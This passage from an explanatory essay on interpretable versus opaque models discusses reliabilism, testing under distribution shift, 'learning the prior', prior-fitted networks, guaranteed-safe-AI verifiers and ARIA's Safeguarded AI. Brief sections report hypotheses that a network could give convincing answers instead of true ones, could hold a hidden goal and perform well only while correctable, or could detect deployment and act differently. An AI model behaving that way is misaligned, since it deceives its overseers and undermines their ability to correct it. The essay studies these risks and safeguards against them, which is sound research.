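- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require a scientist who relies on a verification method to be able to give reasons for trusting it. Durán has since extended their theory from simulations to more kinds of algorithms. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one paper applies the theory to medical AI and holds that transparency helps build trust but is not enough to justify it.

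The same output can also lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. They also complain that the theory leaves open how often a process must be right. They think the answer depends on how serious an error would be, and that most users will need independent certifiers to judge it for them.

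Humphreys raises the problem of errors too rare to affect the statistics but too serious to ignore. A face-recognition program might nearly always identify the right suspect but occasionally implicate an innocent person. Tests are poor at ruling out such errors. A program with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of making no mistakes in 300 independent cases. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake.

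### Readability as a means to something else

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether unreadable models pose a distinct problem. She argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination, which they can often get in other ways. She concluded that people should discuss those goals directly, because focusing on interpretability treats one possible solution as if it were the problem. For instance, a bank could look for discrimination by comparing, across groups, how often it refuses applicants who would have repaid, although it would need to estimate repayment for the people it turned down.

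Testing works best when people can name the problem in advance. Nobody could have written a test for each of the unknown errors that made Caruana's colleagues give up their neural networks. A check across groups is also little help to one person with a complaint. Glenn Rodriguez needed to know whether his own parole score was correct, and he could not learn that from a low average error among other prisoners.

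### Written models that nobody can follow

People who trust tests also point out that many written models are hard to read. A global climate model consists of equations that physicists understand, but it can run to several million lines of code. The philosophers of science Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that nobody can judge its parts separately. Modellers adjust the components for clouds, oceans and ice to work together, and comparisons with the real climate test only the combination. An error in the cloud component may offset an error in the ocean component. If the whole model does well, no one can tell how much the cloud equations contributed, and more accurate cloud equations could make the overall results worse.

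Several recent climate models predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause an amount of warming outside the accepted range, and explaining why has not been easy. But scientists trace some errors by comparing models, so they seem to have a working knowledge of how their models behave, even if they can't fully put it into words. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, blames opacity on poor engineering and thinks programs with well-separated modules let people find and correct mistakes. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides details too, because it lets programmers use a module without knowing what is inside.

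In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things people may or may not know about a computer system: the algorithm, which is the overall rule for turning inputs into results; the code that carries it out; and the run, which is what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular computer. The table applies her distinction to three kinds of model.

| Model | Algorithm | Code | Run |
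|---|---|---|---|
| CURB-65 | Five conditions, one point each | None needed | A doctor can repeat it in her head |
| Climate simulation | Known equations, but their combined effect is hard to follow | Readable in pieces, too long for one person to check | Too many steps to check |
| Neural network | Known training method, but no readable account of the rule it produced | Often short and clear | Engineers can record every number, but most have no stated meaning |

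Engineers can understand a neural network's code completely and still not know what rule its weights carry out. Climate modellers can state the physics but can't follow it through the whole program. COMPAS's algorithm and code are both secret. Publishing them would solve most of that problem, but publishing a neural network's weights would not reveal its rule in a form people can read.

These examples weaken the case for preferring a model just because people wrote it. They do little to weaken Rudin's case for models that people can read, such as CURB-65. They matter more for weather and climate, where even the models people wrote are too large for anyone to inspect in full.

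### What a test covers

Tests provide evidence about the conditions they were run in. Durán and Formanek write that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in "a similar situation". The theory behind Breiman's methods assumes that all cases come independently from the same unknown source. Neither gives a reason to expect reliability when conditions change.

Suppose a model is right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the test cases are unfamiliar, it scores 94.3%. If the share of unfamiliar cases later rises to 30%, its accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though the model has not changed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote worries that opacity in medicine may lead to this kind of failure when a model is used on new patients, and may also worsen the decisions doctors make with the model's help.

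Testers can respond by deliberately changing the conditions. Breiman fitted his ozone forecasts to the first five years of data and tested them on the last two. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and he counted the project as a failure. London wants developers to use data from varied real settings and look for where accuracy breaks down. Such a test would have shown the 60% in the example separately. But it can't cover changes that nobody thought of or that no data exist for.

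Another response is to restrict a model to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. London compares this to approving a drug for particular illnesses. The restriction depends on people noticing when those conditions no longer hold. If a hospital stopped sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, the pneumonia network would be operating outside the conditions it was tested in, but the patients' records on arrival would look the same as before.

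Developers can also keep checking a model in use, which is useful because, as Hoadley put it, "things do change". His company monitored its scores and rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. Breiman agreed, and said that developers should rebuild models with data from the new conditions. As well as testing, the company used written assumptions. It forced scores to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased, and its engineers adjusted some weights by judgement to make up for known weaknesses in the data. Hoadley's colleagues added these assumptions partly to help the scores stay reliable through changes that the test sample did not contain.

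Some predictions have no suitable test. David Cox, a British statistician who also commented on the paper, gave two examples from the time: the future course of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in the United Kingdom, and the effect on cancer in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed. When officials have to act without enough data, he thought it reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He disagreed with Cox about problems with plenty of data, because he thought it made no sense to start with a formal model for many of them.

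## The case for giving learned models an explicit prior

Hoadley's colleagues wrote a few assumptions into a fitted credit score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed going much further in *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020). He suggested that people should supply the whole prior, while computers learn from more data than anyone could read.

### Why a network's own prior is a problem

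Christiano worries about the inductive bias that guides a network's predictions in new conditions. This bias comes from technical choices, such as how engineers adjust the weights and whether they penalise large ones. Engineers didn't make those choices to match their beliefs about the world, and the result differs from what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. The network may therefore generalise in ways nobody would endorse.

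A companion essay, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* summarises, explains why Christiano considers this a safety problem. People will want predictions they can't check. A network might learn to predict as accurately as possible, or it might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would find convincing. Both policies give the same answers to questions the trainers can check. Christiano suspects that the second is simpler, in which case a bias towards simple functions would favour it. He also fears that a network could acquire an unrelated goal and predict well only while people can correct it.

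D'Amour's eye-pressure scores support the concern about new conditions. The argument for replacing the prior doesn't depend on the conjecture that convincing answers are simpler to learn than true ones.

### The method step by step

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) gives a simplified version of the method, which Beth Barnes worked on with Christiano. It uses a set of known cases, D, in which each input x has an answer y. It also uses a set of new cases, D\*, which have no answers yet and may differ from the old ones. For example, D could contain forecasting questions from past years, and D\* could contain questions about the years ahead. The method also needs a text of background claims, z. For the health office with its weekly case counts, z might include the claim that a disease can't infect more people than the town contains.

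1. People judge how plausible various texts are, usually by comparing two at a time. A network learns to imitate these judgements, which gives an estimate of log P(z) for any text.
2. People take a text as true and judge how likely it makes each known answer. Another network learns to imitate them, which gives log P(y | x, z).
3. A computer searches for the text z\* with the highest total:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

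4. People use z\* to predict the answers for a random sample of D\*.
5. A final network learns to imitate those predictions and then answers the rest of D\*.

By Bayes' rule, z\* is the text that people would find most probable if they could study all of D, provided the cases are independent once z is known. The imitating networks are necessary because the search has to score far more texts than people could judge.

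Suppose D\* contains 100,000 cases and people answer 2,000 of them in step 4. Because the 2,000 are a random sample, anything unusual about D\* will be about as common among them as among the other 98,000. The final network therefore only has to handle cases like those it was fitted to, and a held-out test fairly measures how well it imitates people. People, guided by z\*, generalize from old conditions to new ones in step 4, and the test can't show whether they did so correctly. If conditions change again, someone has to draw a new sample and repeat the last two steps.

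### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D\* stand on grass. A network fitted to D could learn what huskies look like, or it could learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D, and Barnes sees no reason to expect a network's bias to favour the first.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that D contains 100 photographs, and that no other breed stands on snow.

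| | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "If the lower half is white, it is a husky" |
|---|---|---|
| People's prior, P(z) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability given to each correct label in D | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| log P(z) | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Log-probability of all 100 labels | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | −9.7 | −14.8 |
| Predicted chance of "husky" for a husky on grass | 95% | 1% |

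The snow rule fits D slightly better, because white is easier to recognise than a breed. If a network gave both rules equal prior odds, the photographs would favour the snow rule by about 62 to 1, and the network would fail to recognise huskies on grass. People judge the snow rule 10,000 times less plausible than the description of the dog. With that judgement as the prior, the search favours the description by about 160 to 1.

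This protection weakens as D grows. Each photograph adds about 0.04 to the snow rule's relative score, so with 224 photographs the snow rule scores higher. (Barnes assumes the two rules fit equally well, in which case the prior determines which scores higher, however large D is.) Near 224 photographs, the two texts have almost equal scores, but the search returns only one, so the prediction for a husky on grass could be 95% or 1%. An average over both texts would give 48%. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano wanted z to represent a full range of beliefs for this sort of reason, although the procedure as written seems to find a single best text.

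A better text could solve the problem. Suppose z describes the dog and adds that the huskies in D happened to stand on snow. If people give this text a prior of 1 in 1,000 and it fits as well as the snow rule, its total is −7.9, the best of the three, and the snow rule can never score higher. A person who reads it knows to ignore the background when the dog is on grass. The equivalent text for pneumonia would include the fact that hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But the search can choose such a text only if a person or program proposes it. Barnes suggests having people write candidate explanations and training a network to produce more like them.

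### Whether people can judge the text

Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In an interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she said she and her colleagues had no version that seemed likely to work. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of z, which has to contain everything useful a network could learn from D. Even a description of what an image network knows would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that words could convey what a network knows about how proteins fold.

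Christiano answered that z could be as large as a library. People would consult it through other AI systems, which would find the relevant passages or argue over what they imply. *Notes on Learning the Prior* accepts that this could work for making predictions, since someone labeling a photograph of a dog only needs the passages about similar dogs. Judging P(z) is harder because it requires assessing the whole library.

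Barnes also considers using a neural network as z, with notes that explain what each part detects. A reader might find that the part labelled "snow" triggers the part labelled "husky" without any signal from the ears, tail or coat, and reject the network as implausible. Christiano later came to think that z would need a structure like the ordinary learned network's, and the researcher Geoffrey Irving expects it to end up as weights. The method would then depend on people being able to read a large network, which Caruana's colleagues could not do.

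People's judgements of a long text may also be inconsistent. *Notes on Learning the Prior* takes P(z) to be the probability that every claim in z is true. For a thousand independent claims, each 99% certain, this is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The right probability depends on how the claims are related, but a person can only think about a few of them at once.

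Judgements about small groups of claims don't always determine how probable a whole text is. Suppose one text claims that the result of rolling a four-sided die is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Another text has the same first two claims, but its third is "2 or 3". In both texts, each claim has a probability of one half and each pair of claims a probability of one quarter. The whole first text also has a probability of one quarter, but the second contradicts itself. An AI system arguing for the second text could truthfully quote the probabilities of its pairs. Irving and his colleague Rohin Shah think researchers need to understand when such arguments fail, so that they know how much of a safety margin to allow. Barnes points out that people don't need to state P(z), only whether a change makes z more or less plausible. That avoids the tiny numbers, but people could still overlook the contradiction.

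Richard Ngo, commenting on Barnes's account, objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that scientists use priors too, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple, elegant ones. She added that if people thought a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. The method therefore uses the best prior people have, but that prior may still be wrong. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have given that belief a high prior when it appeared in z. Only data on patients who had smaller operations could have corrected them, and D might not have contained any.

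Ngo also asked why engineers shouldn't just train a network to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for suspicious explanations. Barnes answered that nothing would force the explanations to match the network's actual reasoning. Rudin makes a similar complaint about post-hoc explanations. In Barnes's method, a text gets a high score only if people who rely on it predict the known answers well.

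The search can also bring back the network's bias. Suppose the search examines a million texts, and the network that imitates people's judgements greatly overrates one text in 100,000. About ten texts will then have inflated scores, and a search for the highest score will probably choose one of them. Barnes proposes repeatedly showing people the texts the search currently ranks highest and retraining the imitating networks on their judgements. This works if people can recognise a bad text.

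Barnes accepts that the final network could still fail on rare occasions, even when it usually imitates people well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that no sample is perfectly random in practice. For example, a network could learn to track the date and behave differently once it is in use.

### Priors written as simulators

Other researchers have found ways to put a chosen prior into a network without writing it as a text. In 2022, Samuel Müller, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described prior-fitted networks. Someone first writes a program that simulates data sets, and makes the program produce most often the patterns they consider most likely. The network reads a simulated data set with one answer hidden, and predicts that answer. Training reduces the average of

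$$-\log q(y^* \mid x^*, D)$$

where q is the probability that the network gives to the hidden answer y\*. This is a proper score, so the best possible network states the true probability of each answer among simulated data sets that match what it has read. That probability is the one Bayes' rule gives, with the simulator as the prior.

Suppose a simulator picks a coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips the coin four times. Among the simulations that start with three heads, four in five have heads again on the fourth flip, so a network trained on them should predict an 80% chance of heads. If the simulator instead produces fair coins 99% of the time and two-headed coins 1% of the time, the prediction after three heads should be about 54%. The network's design and the observed flips are the same in both cases, and anyone who can read the simulator can see why the predictions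 differ.

TabPFN applies this idea to tables of data. Its designers simulated millions of tables from random causal diagrams, favoring simpler diagrams. Given a real table, the finished network fills in the missing answers without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

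Real data can't erase this prior, because the weights stay fixed. But the network only approximates Bayes' rule, and it wasn't trained on tables unlike the simulated ones. Its prior also describes tables in general and includes no medical knowledge. Given the pneumonia records, it would presumably repeat the asthma error, since nothing in a general simulator makes that pattern implausible. To prevent the error, the simulator would need to include how hospitals treat asthma patients.

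### Distilling a prior into starting weights

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) describes a network that does keep learning after it has received its prior. The researchers worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". They wrote a prior that builds rules at random from a few basic operations, so that short rules are more likely than long ones. They then repeated these steps 25,000 times:

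1. Draw a language from the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from the language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn the language better.

With the resulting starting weights, a network should quickly learn any language in the prior. On 56 test languages, this network needed about as many examples as a program that applied Bayes' rule to explicit rules. An ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many. The program took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the network with the resulting starting weights took at most five minutes.

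Unlike the explicit program, the network was fast enough to train on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. McCoy and Griffiths reported in their 2023 preprint that the network beat an ordinary one at recursion (phrases containing other phrases) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure). *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the 2025 paper, disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English.

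*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) used the same method to give a network a prior that favours short logical rules. The researchers compared the network with people who had sorted objects with four yes-or-no features into two categories in old psychology experiments. In one experiment, the network learned from nine of the 16 possible objects and matched people's answers closely on all 16 (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). An ordinary network gave the same answer for every object.

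The network did less well in another experiment, where it learned the training objects but did not extrapolate in line with its intended prior. By the end of training, people and the network both sorted the eight training objects almost perfectly. For each of the eight new objects, however, the network favoured the opposite category from the one most people chose. People put an object with none of the features in the first category 66% of the time, while the network gave this a probability of 14%. The explicit model whose prior the researchers had tried to copy agreed with the majority of people on all eight new objects.

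### What the starting weights contain

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) suggest in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that networks like McCoy and Griffiths's don't acquire a preference for simple rules. They prepared some networks on mostly simple languages and others on mostly complex ones, and both groups did equally well afterwards. Preparation on a single language could help as much as preparation on 5,000, as long as that language required something useful such as counting. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that is poor at counting. They conclude that the starting weights contain useful mechanisms, such as counters, that the networks can use in later training.

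*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the method adds a prior in the usual sense. McCoy and Griffiths's network starts from favourable weights, but its later training only reduces its error on the new data, with no term that rewards plausible rules. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues let it run for about 50, the network's error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

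New data normally outweighs a prior, but another pass through the same ten strings adds none. A Bayesian who rereads them has no reason to change her mind, whereas the network moves further from its starting weights with each pass. Stopping training early might substitute for a prior, because the network can then reach only nearby functions. Other researchers had proved a result of this kind, but Well and colleagues reply that the proof covers a much simpler model, and that there is no evidence that the resulting prior is the one McCoy and Griffiths wrote down.

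They also object to measuring success with an F-score that compares the network's 25 most probable strings with the language's 25 most common ones. They tested one of the published networks on a language whose strings consist of n As followed by n Bs, and checked how far it could count before it ended a string in the wrong place.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score (1 is perfect) | Largest n with a correct ending |
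|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The explicit program learned the general rule, so it is correct for every n. The network got as far as 51 after seeing nothing longer than 4, which suggests that preparation had given it some ability to count, but more examples did not lead it to the general rule. A test on random strings would almost never reveal the problem, because strings in this language stop growing with probability one third at each step, so only about one in five million has an n above 38.

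Some biases survive a great deal of further training. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* describes a language model with a billion parameters that was trained first on formal languages with nested structure and then on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. The paper reports that the early training reduced the model's later error more than the same amount of extra ordinary text would have. The formal languages affected what the model learned, but the result doesn't show that the model followed a prior that anyone had written.

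### What a written prior implies

Even a prior that stays in place may not express what its author believes. The statisticians Andrew Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt argued in 2017 that people can often understand a prior only together with the likelihood, the part of a model that connects its parameters to data. An analyst can see this connection by running a prior predictive check. Before using real data, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates outcomes from them, and asks whether those outcomes are believable.

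Suppose an analyst wants to predict deaths from pneumonia using

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.1 + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where x_j is 1 if a fact, such as confusion, is true of the patient and −1 if it is not. With every weight at zero, the risk is 11%, about the death rate in Caruana's data. The analyst doesn't want to prejudge the weights, so she gives each one a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what this prior predicts, along with two narrower alternatives.

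| Facts about each patient | Standard deviation of each weight | Simulated risks below 1% | Between 1% and 99% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 46% | 16% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 46 | 0.5 | 23% | 74% | 2% |

The wide prior implies near-certainty about whether most patients will live or die, even though it looks cautious. A weight of 10 means that the odds of death are about 485 million times higher for a patient with the fact than for one without it. In a model that adds up the same facts to predict blood pressure, the same weight would mean a believable difference of 20 mm Hg. The narrow prior works well with five facts, but with 46, the number in Caruana's data, the small effects add up and about a quarter of the simulated risks are again extreme.

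Asthma would also lower the risk of death in half of the simulations, because each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. A doctor who noticed this could ask the analyst to rule out negative weights for asthma before fitting the model. The records could then push the weight towards zero but could not make asthma look protective.

She could not make the same request about a neural network, because no single weight stands for asthma. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* describes it as unclear how to express beliefs about a task as a prior over a network's weights, and proposes learning the prior from other data sets. People still can't read the learned prior. Nalisnick et al. (2021), in *Predictive Complexity Priors*, warn that priors on weights can look harmless and still damage a model's predictions. They suggest defining the prior by comparing the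 model's predictions with those of a reference model. If the reference model were a short pneumonia score that doctors could read, they would at least know which predictions the prior favoured.

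## Explicit models written with the help of learned ones

Choosing priors can shape how a network learns, but people still can't read the resulting network. Another approach is to have computers find or write a structured model, then rely on that model because people can inspect it. CORELS did this on a small scale by searching for a short list of rules that predict arrests. Language models can now write much longer models as computer code.

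### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems used in dangerous settings should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests can't provide one because conditions can change after testing. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

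Their alternative has three components:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen if the AI system took a given action
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, for example by setting a maximum probability of harm
- a verifier, which uses the world model to check the system against the specification

The AI system proposes an action or a policy. The world model predicts the proposal's possible outcomes, and the verifier compares them with the specification. If the proposal passes, the verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that outsiders can check.

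Rudin wants people to be able to read the model that makes the predictions. In this approach, the AI system can remain a black box as long as people can trust the world model, the specification and the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may be easier to read than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a method for playing it well, but they accept that this may vary by field.

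### A world model for pneumonia

Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models. Some steps in such a program are random, so the program defines a probability for each outcome. The example below describes pneumonia patients and uses invented numbers. The function flip(p) returns true with probability p.

```
def usual_care(asthma):
    return "intensive" if asthma else "ordinary"

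def dies(asthma, care):
    severe = flip(0.50 if asthma else 0.30)
    if not severe:
        return flip(0.02)
    return flip(0.14 if care == "intensive" else 0.30)
```

Suppose the specification forbids any decision that raises a patient's risk of death more than one percentage point above what it would be under the care such patients usually receive. A neural network has learned from hospital records that asthma appears to lower the risk of death, so it proposes ordinary care for a patient with asthma. In the program, half of such patients are severely ill and have a 30% risk of death under ordinary care, while the other half have a 2% risk, so the overall risk is 16%. Under the care they usually receive, it is 8%. The proposal therefore fails the check, which can be run without inspecting the network.

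An auditor could question almost every line of the program:

- Severe cases in ordinary care have a 30% risk whether or not the patient has asthma. If the figure for asthma were 40%, the overall risk for an asthma patient in ordinary care would be 21%.
- The 14% risk in intensive care assumes that a bed is free. Patients in the program never compete for beds.
- The 30% is a single number, although few asthma patients in the records had ordinary care. A range would show how little anyone knows about them.

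She might also doubt that patients with asthma arrive more severely ill. Caruana noted that they tend to seek care sooner. Suppose that only 21% of them are severely ill on arrival, and that intensive care makes no difference, so severe cases have a 30% risk with or without it. The table compares the two versions of the program.

| Patient and care | Risk of death if intensive care works | Risk of death if asthma patients arrive less ill |
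|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 8% | 8% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 16% | 8% |

If every hospital followed usual care, the records would cover only the top two rows, and both versions would fit them. Given the version in which asthma patients arrive less ill, the verifier would prove that ordinary care is safe for these patients, and the proof would contain no mistake. Choosing between the versions would require medical knowledge or new data, such as how ill each patient was on arrival.

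### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People can ask what an action would lead to |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | People can check whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
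| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that experts have fully audited | People have examined every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they follow from the laws of physics | Physics replaces the experts' judgement |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The guarantee needs no assumptions about the world |

A level 1 simulator could predict what would happen to an asthma patient in ordinary care, but an auditor who disagreed with the prediction could not identify a specific line as wrong. The pneumonia program would reach level 3 once doctors had audited it. Level 4 seems out of reach for most of medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics could not predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

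They also place models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the epidemic simulators they give as examples, since nobody has derived the spread of a disease from physics. A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

### Programs that language models have written

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested asking language models to write probabilistic programs for these systems, and expected predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

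Early work suggested that this difficulty was manageable. In 2024, Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman had language models propose probabilistic programs, fit them to data and criticise the results. They reported that the programs were about as good as those written by human experts.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score on a task, while a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. On a public leaderboard for combining data from single cells, 40 of the system's methods beat the best human-written ones, and the top method improved on the best published score by 14%. The system also wrote 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble,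 which combines forecasts from many expert teams. But the researchers tested these programs on past data, whereas the expert teams had made their forecasts in real time.

Accuracy therefore looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, at least for tasks where programs can be scored on past data. But the programs may be hard to read, because the search keeps any change that raises the score, even if the program grows long or calls a library that fits hundreds of decision trees. A score based on hospital records would also not distinguish between the two pneumonia programs.

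Explicit models written with the help of learned ones could also become too long for people to read quickly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. People would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. At 200 lines an hour, an expert would take two working weeks just to read a program of that length.

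For ordinary software, a proof can replace much of this reading. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers. If the program were a huge table of unexplained answers, 120 successful tests would reveal little about the next case, but a proof could cover every pair of numbers. People would then have to read only a short definition of multiplication. A forecasting model has no such definition to check against, because its own lines are the claims about the world that need checking. Readers may miss errors in those lines ("Whether people find errors in assumptions they can see").

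### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a world model can be wrong, and they want the guarantee to reflect this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably stays safe in the model for n steps. The probability that it stays safe in reality is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.1% a day, this is 97% for 30 days but only 69% for a year. They therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods and switching to a backup if observations contradict the model. But someone has to choose ε, because the proof doesn't determine it. An auditor convinced that asthma patients arrive less ill would probably choose a very small ε.

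Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complicated for any model to support a guarantee. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't show that a readable one is possible, because the accurate model might exist only in the system's weights.

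They concede much of this point for human behaviour, since they doubt that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and requiring safety under every one. For example, some patients in ordinary care might tell a nurse when they feel worse, and others might not. To pass the verifier, a policy would have to be safe even if no patient told a nurse. A longer list is less likely to omit what people really do, but it makes useful policies more likely to fail the check.

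Worden argues that these behaviours can't be left out, because AI affects people's social lives as much as the physical world. He also wants the world model written in symbols or conventional software, since he thinks nobody can derive general properties from billions of network weights. Meeting both demands would require writing an explicit model of much of human society.

Shrinking a world model to save computing time can make it harder to read. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models that engineers could use to test AI systems in simulation. Different models can give exactly the same probabilities for the outcomes of every sequence of actions, so engineers can choose one that takes less computing time. They can merge states that behave identically, such as two kinds of patient who respond the same way to every treatment.

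Compressing a model further may require quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but can be negative. For example, a model might give three states the values 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2. Its predictions of outcomes would still be correct, but nobody could interpret the −0.2 as a chance or simulate the states one step at a time. Since the compressed model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, engineers could run it while auditors read the original, provided the original is readable.

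### Safeguarded AI's move to cybersecurity

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to put these ideas into practice. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" made up of a formal world model, safety specifications and learned components that would propose policies and generate guarantees. The programme aimed to show that such systems were useful in business and in safety-critical work, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

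In late 2025, ARIA stopped its work on training specialised AI models and moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the programme had intended to train into specialised ones. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

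ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. Software suits this method because its rules are already written down. Modelling a physical supply chain takes more groundwork, which for one team in the programme included interviewing more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry.

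Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as computers take over the proofs, so the programme is developing tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She describes scientific models, including those for epidemics and weather, as another frontier, where the verifier may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. Both pneumonia programs are consistent, so this check would also pass the wrong one. The programme ends in late 2027 and has started with cybersecurity, so it may produce little evidence about forecasting.

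### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that the two governments would provide C$300 million. The core of the design is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

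1. Software rewrites most training texts as records of who claimed what. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" becomes "this author claimed that asthma lowers the risk of death". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts.
2. The network learns to explain these records. For each claim, it has to estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether someone would make it.
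3. When a user asks a question, a component called the Explainer can propose statements that bear on the answer. The network estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over them.
4. Separate code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far.

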